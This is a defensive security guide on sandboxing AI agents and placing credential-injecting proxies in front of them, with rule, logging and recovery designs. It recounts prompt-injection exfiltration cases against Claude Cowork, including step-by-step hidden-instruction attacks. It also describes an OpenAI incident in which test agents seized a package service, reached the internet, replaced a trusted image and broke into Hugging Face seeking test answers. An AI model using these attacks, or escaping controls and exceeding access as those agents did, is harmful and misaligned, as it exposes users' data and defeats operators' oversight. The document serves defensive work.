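The company should test the finished sandbox before giving the agent any real work. Unless otherwise noted in the table, an engineer runs each attempt inside the sandbox, using the agent's user account. The engineer should first confirm that the direct connections and lookups work on an unrestricted machine, because a mistyped address could otherwise look like a successful block.

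| Attempt | Required result | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to an outside website, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Fails | VPC Flow Logs, marked REJECT |
| Connect directly to an outside server on the usual SSH and database ports | Fails | VPC Flow Logs, marked REJECT |
| Look up an outside site's name | Fails | The DNS resolver's query log |
| Request a credential from the metadata service, at its IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | Fails | The test's own output, and the host's firewall log if a local rule blocked it |
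| Ask the proxy for a website that isn't on its allowlist | The proxy refuses | The proxy's log |
| From a machine outside the proxy's network, read a sales file with a test credential for the reporting role | AWS refuses | CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests to its services |
| Read a sales file through the proxy | Succeeds | The proxy's log and CloudTrail |

The last attempt matters as much as the others because a sandbox with a broken network would pass every test that requires a failure. For the test from another machine, the credential must have permission to read the chosen file. Otherwise, AWS might refuse the request because that permission is missing, and the test wouldn't show whether the network rule works.

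The company has to switch on some of these logs beforehand, including CloudTrail's records of individual file reads. VPC Flow Logs also leave out traffic to the metadata service and Amazon's DNS, according to Open Exam Prep, so a lack of entries doesn't prove that the sandbox never tried to reach them. A container with no network sends no traffic to log, so the engineer has to rely on the error messages inside it.

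A restart can erase local firewall rules, and a new machine image or launch setting can turn the metadata service back on, so the company should repeat the test after each such change. The test is short enough to run automatically before every report, and the job should stop if any result is wrong.

### What isolation hides from the company

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When business customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the EDR out, so the EDR registered the whole virtual machine as a single opaque process.

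Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork event logs after the fact, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. With a closed network, the proxy can monitor traffic leaving the sandbox in real time. But it can't show which commands the agent ran or which local files it changed, and investigators may need both to explain a suspicious request.

A company could install monitoring software inside the sandbox, but an agent with administrator rights might be able to disable it. The software should also send its data through the proxy or a similarly restricted channel, since a direct connection would give the agent another way out. For the nightly report, which uses a fresh sandbox and a few known files, the proxy's log and a saved record of the agent's commands are probably enough. Going without monitoring inside the sandbox is more serious on an employee's computer, where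 the agent can change the employee's own files and the security team may be relying on live alerts.

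## Which requests the proxy should allow, and the misuse it cannot see

With every other route closed, the proxy's rules determine what the agent can do. The narrow AWS policy for the nightly report already limits the agent to certain operations on certain files, but it doesn't count requests or check what an upload contains. The proxy can do both, because it reads each request before signing it.

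### Rules for the nightly report

A rule can test who is calling, which operation they want, on which resource, with which parameters, and how often. Some of these tests are easy to get wrong. Some services receive every operation at the same web address, with the operation named in the request body, so a proxy that checks only addresses can't tell a read from a deletion. The same resource can also be written in several ways, and the proxy must interpret each one exactly as the service will. Anthropic similarly warns that Cowork must follow symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other files, before checking a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Parameters can matter as much as the operation. For example, when an agent creates a GitHub repository, one parameter determines whether the public can read it.

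The company could give the proxy these rules, shown here in a simplified notation:

```
caller   tonight's "nightly-report" session

allow    GET  acme-data/sales/<date>.csv
         if the date is in the last 31 days,
         up to 40 reads and 200 MB per session

hold     GET  acme-data/sales/<date>.csv
         if the date is older

allow    PUT  acme-data/reports/nightly.csv
         once per session, up to 1 MB,
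         with the expected column headings

refuse   everything else
```

GET reads a file and PUT writes one. "Hold" means that the proxy waits for a person's approval. On the night of 7 October 2026, the agent might make these four requests:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read `sales/2026-10-06.csv` | Allow | The file is recent and the session is within its limits |
| Read `payroll/2026-09.csv` | Refuse | No rule mentions payroll |
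| Read `sales/2025-10-06.csv` | Hold | The file is more than 31 days old |
| Write `reports/nightly.csv`, with refunds left out of the totals | Allow | The file name, size and headings are all correct |

AWS would also refuse the payroll request, but its policy covers the whole sales folder, so only the proxy's rule stops the agent from reading last year's sales file. The agent may have a good reason to read it, such as comparing this October with the last one. Hartman suggests three levels of approval. His broker grants low-risk requests automatically, notifies a person about moderate ones, and requires an immediate decision on high-risk ones from someone who has confirmed their identity with an extra login step. An old sales file probably belongs at the middle level. There may be nobody to answer in the middle of the night, so the proxy should tell the agent that the request is pending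 and let it finish the report without the comparison. If someone approves the request in the morning, the 15-minute credential will have expired, but the proxy can get a new one when the company reruns the job.

### The false report

The last request in the table does harm even though it satisfies every rule. Suppose a customer writes in an order's comments field that refunds are test entries and that reports should leave them out. The note ends up in the sales file, the agent follows it, and managers read a report that overstates sales. The agent was entitled to write the report, but the proxy used the company's authority to write a file whose contents an outsider had influenced. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

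An attacker could distort the report by placing fake orders, even if the agent ignored every planted instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route of attack, with attacker-supplied values in financial operations as one example.

The proxy could compare the night's total with the previous night's and hold the report if the change is large. That would catch a large forgery but miss a small one. To be certain of the total, the proxy would have to add up the sales files itself. If an ordinary program can do that, the company should have the program calculate the figures and let the agent write only the commentary. The commentary could still mislead, but the figures would be correct.

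Harm can also build up over several permitted requests. Suppose the sales files contain customers' names, and the managers who receive the report aren't supposed to have them. A planted instruction could make the agent read 31 files and copy the names into the report. The rules allow each of these requests, so checking them one at a time won't reveal the problem. The 1 MB limit caps the loss on any one night, but an attacker who repeats the attack every night for a month can get about 30 MB out. In the 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub, the agent combined permission to read private projects with permission to publish in a public one. A proxy can catch some of these combinations if it records what the session has already read, for example by holding any public post from a session that has opened a private project.

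### Files sent to an attacker through Anthropic's own service

Rules that check only the destination leave far more room for misuse. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of sites. The list included api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's API, because Cowork has to call the model. That address also offers the Files API, which lets anyone with an Anthropic API key upload files to their own account.

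Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the danger before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on the feature of Claude's chat service that runs code. The attacker plants instructions for Claude to save one of the user's earlier conversations as a file and upload it with the attacker's API key, which sends it to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. Claude often refused when the instructions contained a key, until Rehberger surrounded the malicious code with harmless lines. He reported the flaw on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. By 30 October, it had confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report.

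The security company PromptArmor then used the same route against Cowork, two days after Anthropic released it as a research preview. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a short note on PromptArmor's post of the same name, is dated 14 January. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* gives the steps:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files.
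2. The user uploads a Word document that poses as a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. An attacker has hidden other instructions in it, in white one-point type.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the skill.
4. Claude follows the hidden instructions and sends the largest file to the Files API, using the attacker's key.
5. The file appears in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

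Cowork never prompted the user for approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way.

Anthropic explains that the proxy checked the destination, found api.anthropic.com on its list of allowed domains and let the upload through. Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but this did not prevent the upload because the attacker had supplied their own credential. Anthropic describes the incident as a risk it missed. That description seems too generous to the company, because Rehberger had reported the same upload route in another Anthropic product less than three months earlier.

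To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts Cowork's calls to the API and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Rehberger had suggested much the same rule in October, that the sandbox should be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

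Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because a call from Cowork looks like any other customer's call once it reaches Anthropic's servers. That is a good reason to check requests before they leave the user's computer, but the check doesn't necessarily need to run inside the virtual machine, where an agent with full control might disable the proxy. A company that copies the fix should probably put the proxy on the host, which can also identify the virtual machine that sent a request.

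Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant". Permitting a site gives the agent every function the site offers, including ones the operator has never heard of. Rehberger warned that other sites on Claude's default list might allow similar attacks. In May 2026, Willison noted a comparable risk with OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, so a prompt injection that leaked such a link would let the attacker download the file.

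The Cowork case is also a reason for the proxy to remove any credential that comes from the sandbox and inject its own, as Docker's does for its standard services. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would forward an attacker's key unchanged. If the proxy replaced that key with its own, an upload to the Files API would go to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it. This protection is weaker on GitHub, because an agent using the correct token can still publish a private file for anyone to read.

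### How well people and classifiers approve requests

A company might ask a person to approve requests it can't decide by rule. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how well this works, based on Claude Code. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in running agents with fewer interruptions.

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe to approve. An experiment in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session,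 but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may well refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model decides in the user's place whether to allow each risky action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it stops about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. The 0.4% is fairly precise because it is based on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. The 83% is based on just 52 real overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers.

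In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Wrongly blocking a command does less harm, because the agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or stops if no user is present.

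These results support using a classifier in place of a tired person clicking through dozens of prompts, but not in place of careful review. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The classifier also wouldn't catch the false sales report, because it couldn't detect that the refunds were missing. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the files the agent has read, since planted text in those files could mislead it.

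A person who had only the finished report would miss them too. An approval request should therefore include something the person can check, such as the agent's total next to one calculated by an ordinary program. Approval requests should also be rare. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a decision about a whole task. For the nightly report, only requests for old files need approval, so an employee might get one prompt a month.

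### Research on rules for tool calls

Several research systems check an agent's actions one step earlier, when the agent calls a tool. A call such as `send_money(recipient, amount)` is easier to judge than the web request it produces. Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads.

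*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task from the user's request. The rules list permitted tools and arguments, and an ordinary program enforces them. If the model later proposes a change, another program checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while the rest need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the experimenters approved every change, and to 0% when a person reviewed them.

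In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model, and attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the recipient's account, so rules based on the request alone couldn't restrict who was paid. Their system, NOMOS, takes its rules from a written company policy instead. One rule permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. No payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent an injected payment to a known recipient, which the policy allows. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee was new and its account number appeared only in the bill.

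In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use rules that take into account what the agent has already done. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and may then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount received. The evaluation assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and looks for any permitted sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal, rather than testing whether an attack fools the model. Sapien blocked 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, it blocked 62–85%, depending on the model, compared with 22–35% for a simple list of permitted tools.

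Information-flow control goes further by restricting how an agent can use untrusted text. In *SPA* (2026), it stopped the last few attacks that had still succeeded but nearly halved the share of tasks completed, often because the system blocked text from passing from one tool to a more sensitive one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway that runs outside the agent's machine and permits payments only to approved recipients, so it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

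| System and test | Attack success, without and with the rules | Tasks completed, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| *SPA*, AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| *aiAuthZ*, banking, 20 attacks | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |
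| Sapien, AgentDojo, agent already under attacker's control | 100% → 5–7% | 1–5 fewer of 97 tasks |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the researchers used different models, attacks and definitions of success. The starting rates also vary widely. The two models in *aiAuthZ* resisted every attack without help, while *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports average success rates of 90.55% and 79.05% for carefully crafted attacks on two agent designs. The banking comparison between Progent and NOMOS is more direct, but it covers only 16 tasks and comes from the makers of NOMOS.

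Fixed attacks may also make a defence look better than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks, which succeeded 8.2% of the time against a filter that had stopped every standard attack on one model. It also found that vague requests are riskier. On banking tasks with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. Sapien avoids the problem of weak test attacks by assuming the agent is hijacked, so its results are the most informative for a company that must plan for a persistent attacker.

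*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that a sound, deterministic defence never misses a violation of the policy it enforces, so whatever still gets through is something the policy permits. In Sapien's tests, more than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, which fixed rules can't judge. One attacker tried to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation while the agent summarised interview notes. The false sales report is the same kind of attack. A gate of fixed rules in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reduced attack success from 98.3% to 43.6%, which still leaves many attacks for other defences to catch.

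Rules don't always reduce how much work an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that a forbidden change that goes through can ruin the task as well as break the policy, because the agent gets no error prompting it to correct the change. In tests on airline customer service, Yu and colleagues found that their rules cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and agents completed more tasks reliably.

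A company with a general-purpose assistant would need a model to write its rules, since nobody could write them by hand for every request. Those rules need checking. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the candidate rules their model wrote for the airline, and 13% of those for a shop, couldn't work as written. One rule required users to log in before the agent did anything, which blocked the tools that logged them in. They caught another kind of mistake by replaying rules against records of earlier sessions, and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls in successful runs. The company could replay each new rule against a month of the proxy's logs before enforcing it.

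The nightly report never changes, so an employee can write its rules once. Rules at the proxy also cover programs that the agent writes, which rules on tool calls handle badly. Tiffany and colleagues had to switch off a tool for running arbitrary Python code because their rules couldn't be used to determine what such code would do. A proxy avoids this problem by checking the requests that the code makes.

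### What the log has to record

When managers discover that the report is wrong, investigators will want to know which agent wrote it, on whose behalf and why. The proxy could record the write like this:

```
time        2026-10-07 02:06:41 UTC
agent       nightly-report, session 8f2c
started by  scheduler, instructions version 14
request     PUT acme-data/reports/nightly.csv, 212 KB
body hash   9b1e…
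decision    allow, under rule set 27
credential  role "reporting", AWS request ID 4T7Q…
result      success
```

The session number identifies the run, and the request ID lets investigators find the same request in AWS's own records. The hash shows whether a saved copy of the report is the one the agent wrote. The version numbers identify the instructions and rules used at the time, which someone may have changed since. If a person approved a request, the log should also record who it was and exactly what the prompt showed them. The proxy should leave the real credential out of the entry so that nobody can steal it from the log.

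This entry would look the same on a night when the report was correct. It doesn't show that a comment in a sales file caused the false report. Investigators therefore also need the exact version of each file the agent read, its commands and the text it was working from. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system that links each of an agent's outputs to the agent's identity, its input, its context and the policy in force. Omega keeps these records in a tamper-evident log, so anyone checking it later can detect alterations. A common way to build such a log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

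Even a complete record doesn't alert anyone to misuse. The company could have a program recalculate the totals each morning and compare them with the report, which would expose the missing refunds within hours. To catch stolen credentials, Hartman recommends planting fake ones that no legitimate job would use and treating any attempt to use them as a sign of compromise. The company could adapt this by adding a decoy file to the sales folder. An agent that opened it would be reading files its task doesn't require, but the decoy wouldn't detect an attack that only altered the totals.

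### Recovering from a request that should not have passed

Some harmful requests will get through, so the company should make the damage reversible. AWS's storage service can keep earlier versions of a file when a program overwrites or deletes it, which lets the company restore the last correct report or the version from before an attack. The company must not let the agent's credential, or any other credential the proxy would add for the agent, delete old versions. It should also keep backups out of reach of these credentials, ideally in a different cloud account, so that one request can't cut off both the data and its backups, as happened at PocketOS.

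Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, works well when someone notices the loss quickly, as Crane did. A slightly wrong sales report might go unnoticed until the accountants reconcile the books at the end of the month, so the company should keep old versions for at least two months. Storing them costs little, since 60 nightly reports of the maximum size take up only 60 MB.

Saved versions and backups cannot take back a payment, an email or a file that an attacker has already downloaded. The proxy can delay payments and emails, for example by queueing outgoing messages for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them, but the company has to stop confidential data before it leaves. The company can therefore set fairly loose rules for writes to files with saved versions, but the proxy should hold or refuse any request that sends data to a new recipient.

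## The proxy as a target for attack

An attacker who takes over the proxy can ignore its rules, rewrite its log and use every credential it holds. Because the proxy decrypts the agents' traffic, the attacker can also read that traffic and plant instructions in the responses the agents receive.

In a tutorial by ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, listing the environment variables in the proxy's container reveals the whole table of credentials, though the demonstration uses only a dummy one.

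### Ten keys in ten places or in one

Suppose a company runs ten agents that each need a different key. The company can give each agent its own key or keep all ten keys in a proxy. Assume that in a given year an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing the key from any one agent and a 1% chance of taking over the proxy. These percentages are invented for illustration.

| In one year | Ten agents with one key each | One proxy with ten keys |
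|---|---|---|
| Average number of keys stolen | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of losing at least one key | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The proxy cuts the average loss to a fifth, but losing all ten keys goes from practically impossible to a 1% risk.

If losing ten keys is ten times as bad as losing one, the proxy is safer on average whenever it is harder to take over than a typical agent. But the damage can grow faster than the number of keys. One key might allow an attacker to delete a database and another to delete its backups, so only an attacker with both could destroy the data for good. Suppose there are n agents, each with a chance p of losing its key, and losing all n keys is D times as bad as losing one. The proxy is then safer if its chance of compromise is below roughly n × p / D. If D is 50 in the example, the limit is 10 × 5% / 50, or 1%, and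 the proxy's advantage disappears.

The table probably makes the arrangement without a proxy look safer than it is, because it assumes the ten thefts are independent. Ten agents often run the same software and read the same documents, so an attacker could get all ten keys with one malicious package or planted instruction.

The proxy must also let each agent use only its own key. If it can't distinguish between its callers, a hijacked agent can use all ten keys without taking over the proxy. If each agent has a 5% chance of being hijacked in a given year, that would happen in about 40% of years. The company also has to delete the agents' old copies of the keys, or attackers could steal keys from the agents as well as attack the proxy.

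### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source proxy that holds keys for many AI providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched the computer for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent them to a domain that resembled the company's own.

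LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is more believable because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, while all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 a minute. The download count isn't the number of victims, since automated build systems often download the same package many times. FutureSearch, which first reported the package to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem, which would have made the warning harder to find.

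Hartman is only partly right to blame the concentration of keys in LiteLLM. The malicious code took whatever secrets were on the machine that installed the package. That machine could be a developer's laptop that used LiteLLM only as a component of another program. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image of the proxy were not affected, because the image uses fixed versions of its dependencies. Many victims therefore probably lost the kind of scattered keys that a proxy is meant to eliminate.

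The attackers benefited from keys concentrated in LiteLLM's own release system. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the company kept permanent keys for publishing its software in environment variables, where every step of the build could read them. One step ran Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying which version to use. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, so the scanner sent them the publishing keys.

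Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. SOCRadar, a security company, describes an August analysis of about 434,000 files stolen from the build systems of more than 2,500 organisations. According to that analysis, 95% of the organisations were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. Most of the known exposure therefore came from the Trivy scanner rather than the LiteLLM proxy.

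A flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in April shows the danger of keeping keys together more clearly. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, says that an outsider with no account could read the proxy's database and reach the credentials it managed. The mistake was in the code that checks callers' keys. In a later *Security Update*, the two executives say they learned of the flaw through their bug bounty programme and released a fix before publishing the details.

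The security company Sysdig observed attempts to exploit the LiteLLM flaw about 36 hours after it appeared in a public database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, also citing Sysdig, reports that attackers used the flaw to access tables containing sensitive information.

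In March, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, based on their investigation so far, nobody could attack the proxy without an account. The flaw was already in the software, and about three days of investigation was evidently too little to support that claim.

Anthropic's deployment guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, still lists LiteLLM among usable proxies and mentions neither incident. The listing is defensible, since fixed versions exist and any popular proxy will sometimes have flaws. But a company that follows the guide has to find out for itself which versions are safe.

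### How agents took over OpenAI's package service

Outsiders attacked the proxy in the LiteLLM cases, but at OpenAI the attack came from the agents that an intermediary was supposed to restrict. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The agents worked in sandboxes, some on training tasks and others on tests of their hacking ability. They needed software packages, but OpenAI didn't want the sandboxes to contact the internet directly, so it ran a copy of JFrog's Artifactory to fetch packages for them.

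This service supplied software, and the agents held a credential for it themselves, so it was not a credential-injecting proxy. But like such a proxy, it was a program that agents in a closed sandbox could reach and that could reach much more than they could.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that lacks a file leaves a note in the service, asking other agents for it. Others find such notes and start using the service as a message board. |
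| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team observes disallowed internet access at around the same time. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test but advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the takeover and shut the service down. |
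| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, removes the shared credential from new work and blocks the flaw behind the takeover. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents use a separate flaw to reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for test answers. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and cut the sandboxes off from the service. |

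The agents were trying to complete their tasks, and no attacker was directing them. The hacking test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

Several design faults made the takeover easier. Many workloads shared one credential for the service, so OpenAI couldn't revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. This credential was also the agents' starting point for gaining administrator control.

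Agents could write to a service they needed only for downloads. OpenAI's timeline refers to "reader" credentials, yet agents used them to post messages without exploiting any flaw. An operator should test what a credential can do instead of relying on its label.

The service also had wider network access than the agents, so an agent that could misuse the service could reach the internet through it. Artifactory is a large product that handles many kinds of package and accepts plug-ins, which gave the agents a lot of code to search for flaws. They found several that were previously unknown. Blocking one left the others, and agents regained internet access within two days of the rebuilt service coming online.

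An agent that controls an intermediary can also tamper with what the intermediary delivers. In July, an agent replaced a trusted software image in the service with its own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. The equivalent in a credential proxy would be a false response from a service that the agents trust.

This was an extreme case. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent and had switched off safeguards to measure hacking ability. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production settings reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An agent that writes a sales report is therefore unlikely to attack its proxy on its own, but an outsider who hijacked that agent might try, using a capable model to carry out the attack.

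OpenAI is now requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate, independent network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. It is blocking this code from reaching the internet, even indirectly, apart from a restricted cache for specific needs. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI will also have its own models regularly search for weaknesses.

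OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This offers limited reassurance, because staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. A new rule for responding to alerts seems more useful. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

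### Whether standard components are safer

Anthropic reports that standard isolation tools, such as virtual machines and gVisor, held up across its products, but its own proxy let Cowork files reach an attacker's account. It advises companies to be wary of custom components, because attackers have tested the standard ones for years.

The events at OpenAI partly support this. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went out through the package service. But that service was a commercial product, not OpenAI's own code, and LiteLLM is popular too. Standard isolation also failed on 19 July, when agents escaped from one of the service's containers through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel.

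Anthropic's failure was also different because nobody took over its proxy. The proxy followed a rule that was too loose, and a better-tested product with the same rule would also have let the files through. The common weakness is probably the difficulty of the proxy's job. A firewall can decide from an address and a port, while a proxy has to interpret complicated requests correctly, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

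### Keeping attackers out of the proxy

Anderson's rule that a reference monitor be small is easier to follow when the proxy serves a single job, such as the nightly report. The proxy only has to recognise a few kinds of request, sign them, hold some for approval and keep a log. It doesn't need plug-ins or connections to dozens of AI providers.

Even a small proxy depends on other people's code, including encryption libraries and build tools. Pinning these dependencies to specific versions keeps out malicious updates, and so does waiting before installing a new one. PyPI gives the example of refusing any package less than three days old, which would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. But attackers were trying to exploit the April flaw after about 36 hours, so a company that waited three days to install a fix might have been too late. PyPI therefore recommends exempting security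 fixes from the delay. Someone has to be responsible for installing those fixes on a proxy full of keys the day they come out.

LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, so users can check that an image came from the company. The signature doesn't show whether the code is safe, and the first signed versions still contained the April flaw.

Agents shouldn't be able to store anything in the proxy or change its settings. The nightly agent has to save its report to the storage service, but it can do that without storing anything in the proxy. OpenAI found this rule difficult to enforce. After it restricted the requests agents could make, the agents began leaving messages in folder names. Removing write access also doesn't protect against flaws that an attacker can trigger with an ordinary-looking request, such as LiteLLM's April flaw.

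### Limiting what a takeover yields

Each session should have its own credential for the proxy, so that an operator can identify an agent in the log and cut it off without affecting the others. Anthropic says that Cowork gives the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for each session, and that revoking it doesn't affect the user's own access. Session tokens limit what a hijacked agent can do, but not what a hijacked proxy can do, since the proxy decides which tokens to accept. They also don't protect functions that require no credential. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents found parts of the rebuilt service that accepted anonymous requests.

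The proxy can request short-lived credentials when it needs them instead of storing permanent keys. Hartman describes an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens support tickets and sends messages. His broker issues a credential for the performance data that lasts 60 seconds, and the other three credentials don't exist until the agent requests them. An attacker who copied such a broker's database would find few credentials that still worked. LiteLLM has made a similar change to its release system, which now publishes to PyPI with short-lived tokens.

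However, the proxy needs a lasting identity to request credentials, and an attacker who controls the proxy can keep requesting them. Some systems also issue credentials with a signing key, and anyone who copies that key can make new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. After a break-in, a company therefore has to replace the signing keys as well as the credentials. Services that accept only permanent keys can't use short-lived credentials.

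Hartman's split between a part that decides and a part that issues credentials gives only limited protection against an attacker who fully controls one of them. An attacker who controls the deciding part can approve any request, then collect the credential through a hijacked agent. One who controls the issuing part can change its code to issue credentials without approval. The split still helps against smaller flaws, such as one that only lets an attacker read the deciding part's database, which contains no credentials. The company can also limit the damage by giving the issuing part no authority to create especially dangerous credentials, such as ones that can delete backups.

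A company can also run separate proxies for sensitive and ordinary keys. In the example with ten keys, dividing them evenly between two proxies halves the largest loss from one break-in. The average loss stays at 0.1 keys a year, but the chance of losing some keys roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. This is worthwhile when keys are much more dangerous together, such as the keys to a database and to its backups. But an attacker can still reach both proxies through a flaw in software they share or through an administrator account that manages both. Using different software avoids the shared flaw but gives the company two products to maintain.

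The proxy's own permissions and network access should be as narrow as the agents'. The nightly proxy has to take on the reporting role and reach AWS's storage service. It doesn't need to start new machines, change firewall rules or edit its own policy, so AWS should deny those requests. A firewall outside the proxy should also restrict its outgoing connections to an allowlist. This would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM code from sending keys to the lookalike domain. It wouldn't stop an attacker from using the keys at the services the proxy must reach, or from hiding stolen data in an account at one of them.

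### Detecting a takeover and acting on it

A company can't rely on the proxy's log to detect a takeover of the proxy, because the attacker may be able to change the log. The proxy should send each log entry immediately to a separate account where it can add entries but not change or delete them. An attacker could still stop sending entries or send false ones, so the company also needs evidence that doesn't come from the proxy.

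For the nightly report, CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests, provides that evidence. A program outside the proxy can compare the requests CloudTrail lists for the reporting role with those in the proxy's log. A request that appears only in CloudTrail suggests that someone has bypassed the proxy's rules or stolen the credential. The comparison won't find a harmful request that appears in both records, and it works only for services that keep such records. CloudTrail entries can also take minutes to arrive, long enough for an attacker to copy the sales files.

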